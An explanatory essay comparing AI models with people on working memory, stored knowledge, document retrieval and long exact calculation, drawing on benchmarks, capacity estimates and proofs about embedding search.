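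Gong tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The sequences had 24 letters and included lures, which are letters that match one at the wrong distance. Gong measured sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real matches that the model detects, F is the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6, which would be a fall from about 90% correct to about 60% if the two kinds of error were equally common. As with people, lures were harder to reject than other non-matches. At N = 2, the median model accepted 79% of the lures next to the target position and only 4% of other non-matches.

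When the models missed a real match, their most important attention heads usually attended to the right place. They attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at N = 2 and 7% at N = 3. When a model wrongly accepted a lure, these heads did attend to the lure, because they locate the letter and the lure has the same letter. But a simple classifier that Gong trained on the models' internal activity could tell lures from real matches almost perfectly, so the models had computed where the letter was but made little use of that information in their answers.

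Gong then changed the models' computation. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. With this removal, the largest model's d′ on the 3-back task rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above the 2.42 it scored on the 2-back task without help. This is strong evidence that interference causes the errors in these models. The removal is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which position is correct to leave its information intact.

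All of this evidence comes from models that are small by 2026 standards. Any system that mixes many items into one representation risks interference, but we can't use the exponent of 0.82 or Gong's sensitivity scores to determine where a frontier model fails.

### Near-perfect scores on human memory tests

Tests of stronger models give very different results. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, the N-back task for N up to 3, and keeping track of people in a text as they moved between cities. All the models scored close to the maximum on all ten. They repeated lists of up to 20 digits without error, whereas people managed 6.88 digits on average, close to Miller's seven.

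These results are hard to reconcile with Gong's, since the smallest models here had only 8 billion parameters. However, they were newer, and Gong's sequences contained deliberate lures and went up to N = 6. Running the same models on both versions of the N-back task would show which difference matters.

A larger problem with the human comparison is that people had to answer after the digits or the story had disappeared from the screen, while the models still had the text in their context windows. A person reading from a sheet of paper can easily repeat 20 digits. A fair comparison would also need scores from people who could still see the text, which the test doesn't include.

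Wang and colleagues also tested the models without the full text in their context window. The models read each text, saved at most four short entries, and then answered from those entries alone. Their scores moved much closer to human scores, especially in digit span, so much of their advantage on these tasks comes from having the exact text available. The restriction did not make Claude Opus 4.6's results on factual questions any more human, possibly because a single entry can summarise much of a text.

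### Combining many items

A test of how much a model can use at once has to make the answer depend on many parts of the text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares tasks by how the necessary work grows with the length of the input. Finding a "needle", a single fact hidden in a long text, depends on one item regardless of length. A test called OOLONG requires the model to sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories and combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length. In OOLONG-Pairs, a variant introduced in the paper, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, and a thousand entries form 499,500 pairs.

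GPT-5 could find single facts planted anywhere in its window of 272,000 tokens. It scored 44% on OOLONG with inputs of 131,000 tokens, but only 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the inputs were 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of the window. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model with a large window may still be unable to do some kinds of work on text that easily fits in it. However, OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. A person who had to answer in one go, without paper, would presumably fail as well.

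Results for newer models are less complete. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic texts of 128,000 tokens and others of up to 365,000. The strongest models did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. In most runs the models could write no more than 16,000 tokens, so some may have run out of space for their reasoning.

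The blog CodingFleet (2026) reports that, on inputs of a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% on eight-needle MRCR but 45.4% on a test that lists the links of a large network and asks which points are a given number of steps from a starting point. These scores are second-hand, but the gap between them is in the expected direction.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives long-context scores only on MRCR. Opper, a company that offers access to many models, lists Astra at 81% on "long-context reasoning" without naming the test. It is probably AA-LCR, which is part of Artificial Analysis's index and has 100 questions about sets of real documents that average 100,000 tokens. If so, one of the strongest models available still gets about a fifth of the questions wrong when the documents fill a tenth of its context window. Some of those errors may not be failures of memory. *Highlight-Then-Summarize*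 (2026) points out that long-context tests mostly score the final answer, so they rarely show whether the model overlooked the evidence or combined it badly.

### Summaries and notes

Some harnesses avoid the problem by keeping the context short. Compaction, which replaces old context with a summary, saves money and removes outdated material that could interfere.

Belcak and colleagues think most long contexts are unnecessary. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, research questions and long documents, with the full history in some runs and frequent compaction in others. They report that compaction reduces accuracy little or not at all, and that performance on software tasks does not collapse even when the model takes at most one action before its context is replaced. Their harness probably helps, because it keeps long documents in files that the model reads in pieces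 with ordinary commands, so the model can return to a file if the summary has left something out.

Zhang and colleagues found that summarising raised GPT-5's score from 24 to 58 on questions about large bodies of code, many of which did not fit in the context window. But it raised the score only from 44 to 46 on OOLONG, and not at all on OOLONG-Pairs. Summarising works when most of the text is irrelevant. If every entry counts, any short summary may leave out something needed unless the system knows in advance what to keep about each one. The comparison was somewhat unfair to summarising, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money.

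Written notes lose less because the system can add to them without repeatedly shortening what is already there. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex setting that keeps notes from one context window to the next and leaves earlier windows searchable. OpenAI says each round of compaction can drop details such as why an attempted repair failed. With the new setting, the model can search for the original test result even if it never noted it. OpenAI has published no comparison with and without the setting, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

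### Recursive calls

Zhang and colleagues go further and keep the input out of the model's context window. Their harness stores the text as a variable in a Python program and gives the model only its length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model then writes code that splits the text into pieces, calls another instance of a model on each piece and saves the answers in new variables. These calls can make further calls. Only a short extract of any printed output returns to the main model's window.

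To answer a question about pairs of entries, the program can have a model classify each entry and then compare all the labels with ordinary code. For a thousand entries, the model makes at most a thousand judgements, and the code checks all 499,500 pairs without error. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 and the input lengths in tokens.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million) | Research across 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
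|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text as a variable, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The third row helps separate the effects of the components. On OOLONG-Pairs, most of the improvement comes from letting the model run code and handle the text as data, without calling other models. On OOLONG, the same change makes the result worse, and the model does better than GPT-5 alone only when it can also make those calls. Code can count and compare labels, but a person or a model still has to read each entry and decide what it means.

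One level of calls cost an average of $0.33 per question on OOLONG-Pairs and $0.43 on OOLONG, compared with $0.16 and $0.14 for GPT-5 alone, and some questions cost far more. The method also depends on dividing the work well. A call given only one piece of a contract cannot detect a contradiction with another piece, so the main model has to anticipate which pieces might matter and bring them together. Recursion was not always the best choice, since OpenCode, a programming agent with the documents in a file, scored 94 on the research questions.

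### Fast lookup during a task

Another approach lets the system save facts in a small store and look them up while it reasons. Most agents consult such a store at most once per turn, because a request over the network takes too long to repeat at every step. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) put the store inside the agent's own program, where a lookup takes about 100 microseconds instead of about 110 milliseconds.

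They calculate how many lookups a system can afford per reasoning step as

f = (β/(1 − β)) · (r/c),

where β is here the largest share of the total time that memory may take, r is the time for one reasoning step and c is the time for one lookup. If memory may take a tenth of the time and a step lasts one second, a fully local store allows about 953 lookups per step. A store on a remote server allows 0.36, less than one, mainly because turning each query into searchable numbers over the network takes another 200 milliseconds or more.

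In the main experiment, an agent planned a trip and later had to recall five facts that had dropped out of a deliberately short window. Without the store, four models of the GPT-5 generation recalled none of them. With it, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, and between 4.8 and 5 once the software blocked duplicate entries. In the simplest alternative, an agent told to restate the important facts in every reply did just as well, recalling all five. But restating costs more as the conversation grows, and by turn 25 the store was cheaper for every model.

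Khan and Lipizzi argue that a store this fast can count as part of an agent's working memory, but their transcripts are a reason to doubt this. Although the agents wrote to the store throughout the task, they read it only once per run. Before the fix for duplicates, every fact they forgot was in the store but missing from that one reading. A faster store makes frequent lookups practical, but the harness or the model still has to perform them.

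### Holding a text and using it

There is strong evidence that AI systems can hold more text in working memory than people can. If OpenAI's figures are right, GPT-6 Astra can read half a million words once and then reproduce one of eight near-identical passages about 96% of the time. No unaided person could do this, Chao Lu included. An expert with the same text in a searchable file could also find the passage, so the system's only advantage over that expert is speed.

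No evidence yet supports a comparable claim about how many interacting items a system can use. The only precise capacity measurements come from small models, which make the same kinds of errors as people. Frontier models easily handle the three or four items in a standard psychology test, so their limit is higher than these tests can measure. GPT-5's failure on pairs and the sharp performance declines of the models that followed it suggest that this limit is still far below the size of the context window. Recursive calls and code let a whole system process more items by breaking the problem into steps that each involve only a few, as people do with paper and a spreadsheet. A fair test would give experts the same lists and programming tools as the AI system, along with enough time, and then increase the number of interdependent items until one side failed.

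## Knowledge stored in the model and knowledge looked up

An AI system has to get any information that is not in its context window from its weights or from a store outside the model, much as people rely on what they have read and what they can look up.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of reading speed and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. A person who read at that speed for eight hours a day, every day for fifty years, would get through

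238 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.1 billion words.

Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the total could be from 1.5 to 2.6 billion words. Speed-reading courses don't raise the rate much, because the eye takes in only a few letters at each stop and needs time to move to the next. Someone who reads for one hour a day would read about 260 million words.

Language models train on far more. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is roughly 5,400 lifetimes of full-time reading. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest models use tens of trillions of words and that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. No individual comes close, so a large organisation or a whole research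 field is a more interesting human standard for coverage.

### What readers retain

People forget most of what they read. In *Prior knowledge in recalling arguments in bioethical dilemmas*, students read a 1,455-word text (about six minutes' reading) that contained 16 arguments. On average, they could write down 2.5 of the arguments a week later and 1.7 after twelve weeks.

Free recall is a strict test, and knowledge that people use lasts longer. In *As time goes by*, McKee and Orlov (2025) gave Cornell University students the same multiple-choice test at the end of an economics course and again later. In one group of 84 students, the average score fell only from 60% to 54% in a year. But about two-thirds of them had taken another economics course since or were taking one, and a student who forgets one idea and learns another keeps the same score. *The Effect of Passive and Active Education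 Methods Applied in Repetition Activities* describes a common pattern in which forgetting is fast at first and then levels off, even for meaningful material. The small drop from the first week to the twelfth in the other study fits this pattern.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how many bits of information people retain. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer took experiments in which some people had studied words, pictures or music and others had not. He used the difference in their test scores to estimate how much the first group had remembered, then divided by the study time. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material, which adds up over a lifetime to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Landauer (1986), in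 *How Much Do People Remember?*, arrived at about a billion bits by several methods.

The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and Merkle thinks it is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Its size is at least plausible when compared with a separate estimate for language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that an adult's knowledge of English amounts to 12.5 million bits, most of it about what words mean.

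### What the weights hold

A model stores facts in its weights, not in a list. Whenever a training text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", training slightly adjusts many weights to make this continuation more probable. The same weights also help predict other sentences, so different facts share weights, but the facts aren't spread evenly across the model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in one middle layer of a model and made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences with different wording.

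To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorising from learning general rules, because a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. They trained models on random tokens, which contain no rules to learn. If a model predicts such a sequence better than chance, it must have memorised some of it.

In an invented example, a sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, carries 704 bits, because each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. A trained model assigns the sequence a probability p, and an ideal compression program that uses the model needs −log₂ p bits to write it down. If that comes to 104 bits, the model has stored the other 600. Morris and colleagues measured the total savings for each of a series of larger and larger datasets. The total rose until the model was full, then stayed level at about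 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stores no extra information.

This figure may not hold for other models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok? (2026)* used the same method with random labels and a different family of small models, and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues list individual capacities only for models with fewer than 7 million weights, so applying their figure to a commercial model means extrapolating more than a thousandfold.

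A model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits, nearly thirty times Landauer's estimate for a person. At 0.8 bits per weight, it would still hold about six times Landauer's estimate. These ratios are very rough, because Landauer estimated what people can show in a test, while the 29 billion figure is based on storage of random tokens. But frontier models are probably much larger, and only a large error would reverse the conclusion that they store more facts than any individual.

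Dividing 29 billion bits by 15 trillion tokens gives about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 500 tokens or so. A model therefore can't store most of its training text and has to keep mainly what many texts have in common. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less about particular passages and learned more about general patterns.

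### Why rare facts go wrong

A model can use general patterns to predict that a city will follow "The capital of France is", but it can't work out the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century chemist from them. Training adjusts the weights towards a fact thousands of times if thousands of documents mention it, but very few times if it appears only once, and later training can undo those few adjustments.

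In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Knowledge of a field's obscure facts distinguishes a specialist from a well-read amateur, though specialists can also forget an obscure date.

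When a model hasn't stored a date, it usually gives a plausible one, because that is a more probable continuation than a blank. It can invent citations in the same way, since a common surname, a real journal and a likely year can each be good predictions even if no such article exists. Further training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but only if it has some internal sign that its memory is weak. Looking the fact up avoids much of the problem if the search finds it.

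### Retrieval, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a system to answer questions from its archive. The software first splits each document into passages, typically of a few hundred words, which can lose information. If one passage names a drug and the next says only that "it" reduced deaths by a third, a search for the drug may miss the finding about deaths.

An encoder, usually a smaller model, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training brings the embeddings of texts with related meanings close together. Most encoders in the studies below use 768 to 4,096 numbers, called dimensions. The software computes the embeddings once and stores them in an index.

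When a question q arrives, a query encoder turns it into a list E(q) of the same length. The software scores each passage i, with embedding xᵢ, by the inner product

s(q, i) = E(q) · xᵢ,

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With only two dimensions, the question might become (0.8, 0.6) and three passages (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and −0.60. If the software returns the top two, the third passage never reaches the model. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measure success by recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search returns. If the first and third passages were the relevant ones, recall here would be 50%.

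The encoder processes passages before anyone has asked a question, so it can't select details according to their relevance to that question. Many systems therefore fetch perhaps a hundred passages and pass them to a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance more accurately. Reranking takes too much computation to apply to millions of passages, and it cannot restore a passage that the first search left out.

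Finally, the language model reads the best passages and may search again. It can try another word for the same disease, follow a reference or look for opposing evidence. Repeated search also helps with questions that combine several groups of documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test question about moths or insects or arthropods of Guadeloupe. A single query has to come close to all three groups, while a model can run three searches and merge the lists. Repeated searches take more time and fill more of the context window.

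### The limit on combinations

A single embedding search cannot return some combinations of documents, however well the encoder embeds the query. For example, if four documents have two-dimensional embeddings scaled to length one, they lie on a circle, say in the order A, B, C, D. The query is also a point on the circle, and the two highest-scoring documents are the two nearest to it, which are always neighbours. The search can return A and B, or B and C, but it cannot return A and C or B and D, which are two of the six possible pairs. With a third dimension, the documents can sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query that points at the middle of any edge returns the two documents at its ends, so the search can return all six pairs.

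Weller and colleagues generalise this with a short proof. They consider n documents with unit-length embeddings vᵢ in d dimensions. They assume that for every set S of k documents, there is a unit-length query u_S that scores each document in S at least 2γ above every document outside it. The margin γ protects the result against small errors in the embeddings.

Take two different sets, S and T. Choose a document i that is in S but not in T, and a document j that is in T but not in S. Then

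u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ.

Adding the two gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. The embeddings vᵢ and vⱼ both have length one, so they are at most 2 apart, and the two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart. Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d queries. There has to be one for each set, and the number of sets is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Hence

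C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The table gives the smallest number of dimensions that satisfies this inequality at a margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical.

| Documents in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The limit therefore matters little to someone looking for two documents, but a good deal to someone who needs all of a thousand relevant studies. The required dimensions are also lower bounds, so exceeding them does not guarantee success.

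The argument depends on the margin. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) cite a 1985 result that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to separate every set of k documents, however large the collection, if any positive margin will do. For pairs, that is five dimensions. But for pairs among a thousand documents, this construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and rounding in ordinary embeddings would erase it. Bangachev and colleagues prove that the best achievable margin, roughly 1/(2√k), needs a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement by a factor of only about 1.6. Larger collections are thus a minor problem for embeddings compared with larger sets of relevant documents.

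### Why ordinary searches miss documents

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and what they like. The 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct answers. These answers all come from a group of 46 people and cover nearly every possible pair within it. The best embedding models placed less than about 20% of the correct descriptions in their top hundred results. Even when the collection held only the 46 relevant descriptions, the models could not reliably put both answers in the top twenty.

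*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework (2026)* cites these failures as evidence of a fundamental ceiling on what a single embedding can represent. The ceiling exists, but it does not explain the results on LIMIT very well. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly instead of using an encoder, twelve dimensions were enough to return every pair among the 46 documents, while the models that failed had up to 4,096.

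Wikum and colleagues looked for the cause by keeping the document embeddings fixed and using the known answers to compute the best possible query for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the relevant documents. Real query encoders rarely found more than half and often found less than a quarter. Extra training helped only with the training questions. On BRIGHT, a test in which relevant documents often share few words with the question, one retrained encoder found 98% of the relevant documents for questions it had trained on and 25% for new ones.

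An ideal query chosen using the answers gives an upper limit on performance that practical encoders may be unable to reach. Wikum and colleagues prove that a gap between the two can be unavoidable. They construct an artificial task in which changing one word of a query, from "waterproof insulated jacket" to "lightweight waterproof jacket", can call for a completely different set of documents. A small network could solve the task perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need an exponential number of steps to do better than chance. Nobody has shown that real archives are like this. For everyday retrieval, then, the main weakness is in turning a question into a good query, which adding dimensions will not fix.

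Several methods get around both problems, but each has a drawback. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, comes close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Multi-vector search stores a separate embedding for every token of a document and compares them with the tokens of the question. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, it found 99.8% of the relevant documents on new LIMIT questions after training, but it needs far more storage. Weller and colleagues also gave all 46 documents and 1,000 questions to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered every question correctly in one pass. This works only when the whole collection fits into the context window. A practical system usually combines keyword search,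 embeddings and a reranker, and lets the model search again.

### Hard questions on the open web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this kind of repeated search. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. To answer one of them, a system must find a conference paper whose first and fourth authors went to particular universities. Weller and colleagues note that the questions can combine five or more conditions.

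For the human baseline, people who had written questions of this kind tried to answer one another's. They had a web browser, no AI assistant and two hours per question. They gave up on 71% of the questions and got 86% of the rest right, so they solved about a quarter overall. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without a browser and 1.9% with one. Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained specifically for long searches, scored 51.5%. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6.

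Web access alone added 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score. The large gain came when training had taught a model to keep searching, change its approach and combine partial clues. On this test, AI systems have clearly outperformed motivated people who had the same web access and two hours. Their advantage is mostly speed and persistence, and a professional researcher with a week might solve many more of the questions than the volunteers did.

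BrowseComp also gives full marks for finding one fact. A system writing a review of a medical treatment has to find nearly all the relevant trials, and a single correct answer can't show how many the system missed.

### Reviews of the literature

In 2024, the research organisation FutureHouse compared its literature-search system, PaperQA2, with biologists who could use the web and read journals. The test had 248 multiple-choice questions, each about a detail in the body of a scientific paper, and both sides could decline to answer. PaperQA2 answered 66% of all questions correctly, about the same as the biologists' 68%. Of the questions each side chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85% right and the biologists 74%. FutureHouse called the system superhuman, and the claim is fair on the second measure, at least for finding details in papers.

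OpenScholar, which Akari Asai and colleagues presented in the same year, writes longer answers with citations. Experts preferred its answers to those written by other experts 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, but preferred answers from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from OpenScholar's retrieval and checking. GPT-4o alone invented between 78% and 90% of its citations when asked for recent literature, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as the experts.

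Retrieval is thus good at preventing models from citing articles that don't exist. It is less reliable at preventing them from citing real articles that don't support the claim, because a model can still misread a passage. The source may also be wrong. Embeddings measure whether texts are related, not whether they are true, so a retracted trial can score as high as its retraction notice.

Expert preferences are a weak test of completeness because a judge notices a missing study only if she already knows about it. A better test would hide the list of studies in a careful systematic review from the system, then measure how many of them it finds and how many irrelevant ones it includes. The system should be compared with a review team that has a librarian and several months, because that is how people do this work when it matters.

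### One exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI systems. Companies often report a model's score with and without tools. In late 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them. A few months later, Anthropic reported 40% without tools and 53% with them for Claude Opus 4.6.

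Some of the 8 and 13 extra points may come from calculation rather than from looking things up, because Google's tools included code execution as well as search, and Anthropic's included both of these and context compaction. Separating the effects of search and code execution would take four runs, with neither tool, with each one alone, and with both. Questions from a published exam, and sometimes the answers, also end up on the web, so a tester has to block those pages and check the search records.

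Even so, the scores without tools are more striking. Opus 4.6 got about three-quarters of its total from its weights and its own reasoning. No single specialist could answer 40% of such questions from memory, because they range from ancient languages to particle physics. A group with a specialist in each field, a library and enough time might well do better than the model, but there are no scores for such a group.

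### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Searching the literature can also lead to an answer that nobody has written down, as Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986. Some medical articles reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous, reduced platelet clumping and made blood vessels less likely to constrict. Others reported that people with Raynaud's disease, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tended to have viscous blood, clumping platelets and constricting vessels. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease.

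In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed the onset of symptoms in the cold for patients with the primary form of the disease, but not for those whose symptoms came from another illness. The trial is important to the example because any program can link two subjects through a third. 10,000 subjects form about 50 million pairs, and most of the links between them will be trivial or false.

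Swanson's case therefore sets a standard: both halves of the argument were already public, nobody had published the connection, and a later experiment supported it. Swanson was one person with access to a database, so a system that met this standard once would match him. A system that met it regularly, across many fields, would exceed what any individual can do by reading.

Ordinary retrieval is poorly suited to the task. A search for Raynaud's disease returns articles about Raynaud's disease, and the articles on fish oil didn't mention it. BRIGHT is the retrieval test closest to this situation because its relevant documents share few words with the question, and the retrained encoder found only a quarter of them. A model that steers its own search has a better chance. It can search for what is unusual about the blood of people with the disease, and then for what changes blood in the opposite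 direction. It might also make the connection from its weights, which contain some of both literatures. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs for storage. If he was right, a model trained on thousands of times more text than it can store may lack that advantage, but nobody has tested this.

To repeat Swanson's achievement under controlled conditions, researchers would give a model with a known training cutoff a library that ends on the same date. The system would submit a short ranked list of new connections, and experts who did not know the source of each suggestion would check that nobody had published it. Laboratories would then test the system's suggestions alongside random but plausible pairs and suggestions from human specialists who had the same library.

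The published cases do not reach this standard. Genewein and colleagues say AI systems can now run tournaments of competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, but they give no success rate. They are referring to Google's AI co-scientist. In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer in unpublished experiments, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched it. However, they had also given the system their 2023 paper, which reported a large part of the clue, that these elements take their tails from viruses. The inference was useful, but the system did not have to find the two halves in separate literatures.

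A study at Stanford came closer to comparing the system with people. The co-scientist proposed three kinds of drug target for liver scarring, and a human expert chose two others. In liver tissue grown in the laboratory, drugs for two of the system's three targets reduced scarring, while drugs for the expert's targets did not. The comparison involved only five targets and one expert, so the result could easily be luck. Earlier research had already shown that at least one of the successful drug types had effects on liver scarring, so the connection was not new in Swanson's sense.

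## Exact calculation and machine-checked proof

A system that finds every relevant document can still add up the figures in them wrongly. In a long calculation or proof, one mistake can invalidate everything after it, so even a very low error rate matters. If a person or a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the probability of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

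| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A thousand-step derivation is right about 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% accurate, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.99% accurate. Checking for mistakes helps as much as taking more care to avoid them, since someone who makes one mistake every thousand steps but catches nine out of ten has an effective accuracy of 99.99%.

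The formula is only a rough guide, because mistakes tend to cluster and some are harmless. A wrong constant in the middle of a proof may be easy to fix, but one wrong tax rate makes a payroll wrong for everybody.

### How often people slip

William Shanks calculated π by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. His digits were wrong from the 528th place on, and nobody noticed until D. F. Ferguson repeated the calculation in the 1940s.

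Raymond Panko, who spent years collecting studies of spreadsheet errors, found that people typically make mistakes in 1 to 5% of the cells they fill in. At a 1% error rate, a sheet with 100 formulas would be free of errors only 37% of the time. Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in 88% of them.

Nobody has a comparable rate for published proofs, though there are famous cases. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it in 1890. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure that it was correct. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, writes in *Human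 mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that nine years ago he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details.

### What a model can compute in one pass

A language model uses the same number of layers to compute each token, whether the token is easy or hard. If it has to state the product of two long numbers without intermediate steps, it writes the leading digit first, even though a carry from the lowest digits can change that digit.

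In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what such a model can compute in a single pass. If the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, then any problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits for this class consist of simple gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow with the input, but the number of layers may not, so a circuit can do many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

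Tracking the order of five cups through a series of shuffles seems to need more than TC⁰, because each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the neighbouring class NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no model of this kind can give the final order in one pass for every number of shuffles.

The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order after each shuffle, because each written step gives it another pass and the text holds the intermediate results. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough for this and many similar tasks. If the number of steps can grow polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

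These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length and the best possible weights, so we cannot use them to work out the length at which a particular model fails. They also do not explain why models have been bad at multiplication, since TC⁰ circuits can multiply. The obstacle seems to be training. In 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained small models directly on the products of four-digit numbers, and the models got almost none right. A model of similar size got them all right after training that began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them.

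### Long calculations without tools

Nouha Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and 4% of four-digit ones. A year later, Yuntian Deng found that o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with reasonable accuracy.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) separated execution from planning by giving models the whole plan. The models had to look up the number listed for each word in a series and keep a running total. Large models answering without written reasoning managed only a few steps at a time. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and GPT-5 more than a thousand. Models without reasoning also became less accurate once their own earlier mistakes were in the context window. Their errors are therefore not independent, and pⁿ, which assumes they are, is too high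 for these models.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet, code or other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself and had three former medallists grade the answers.

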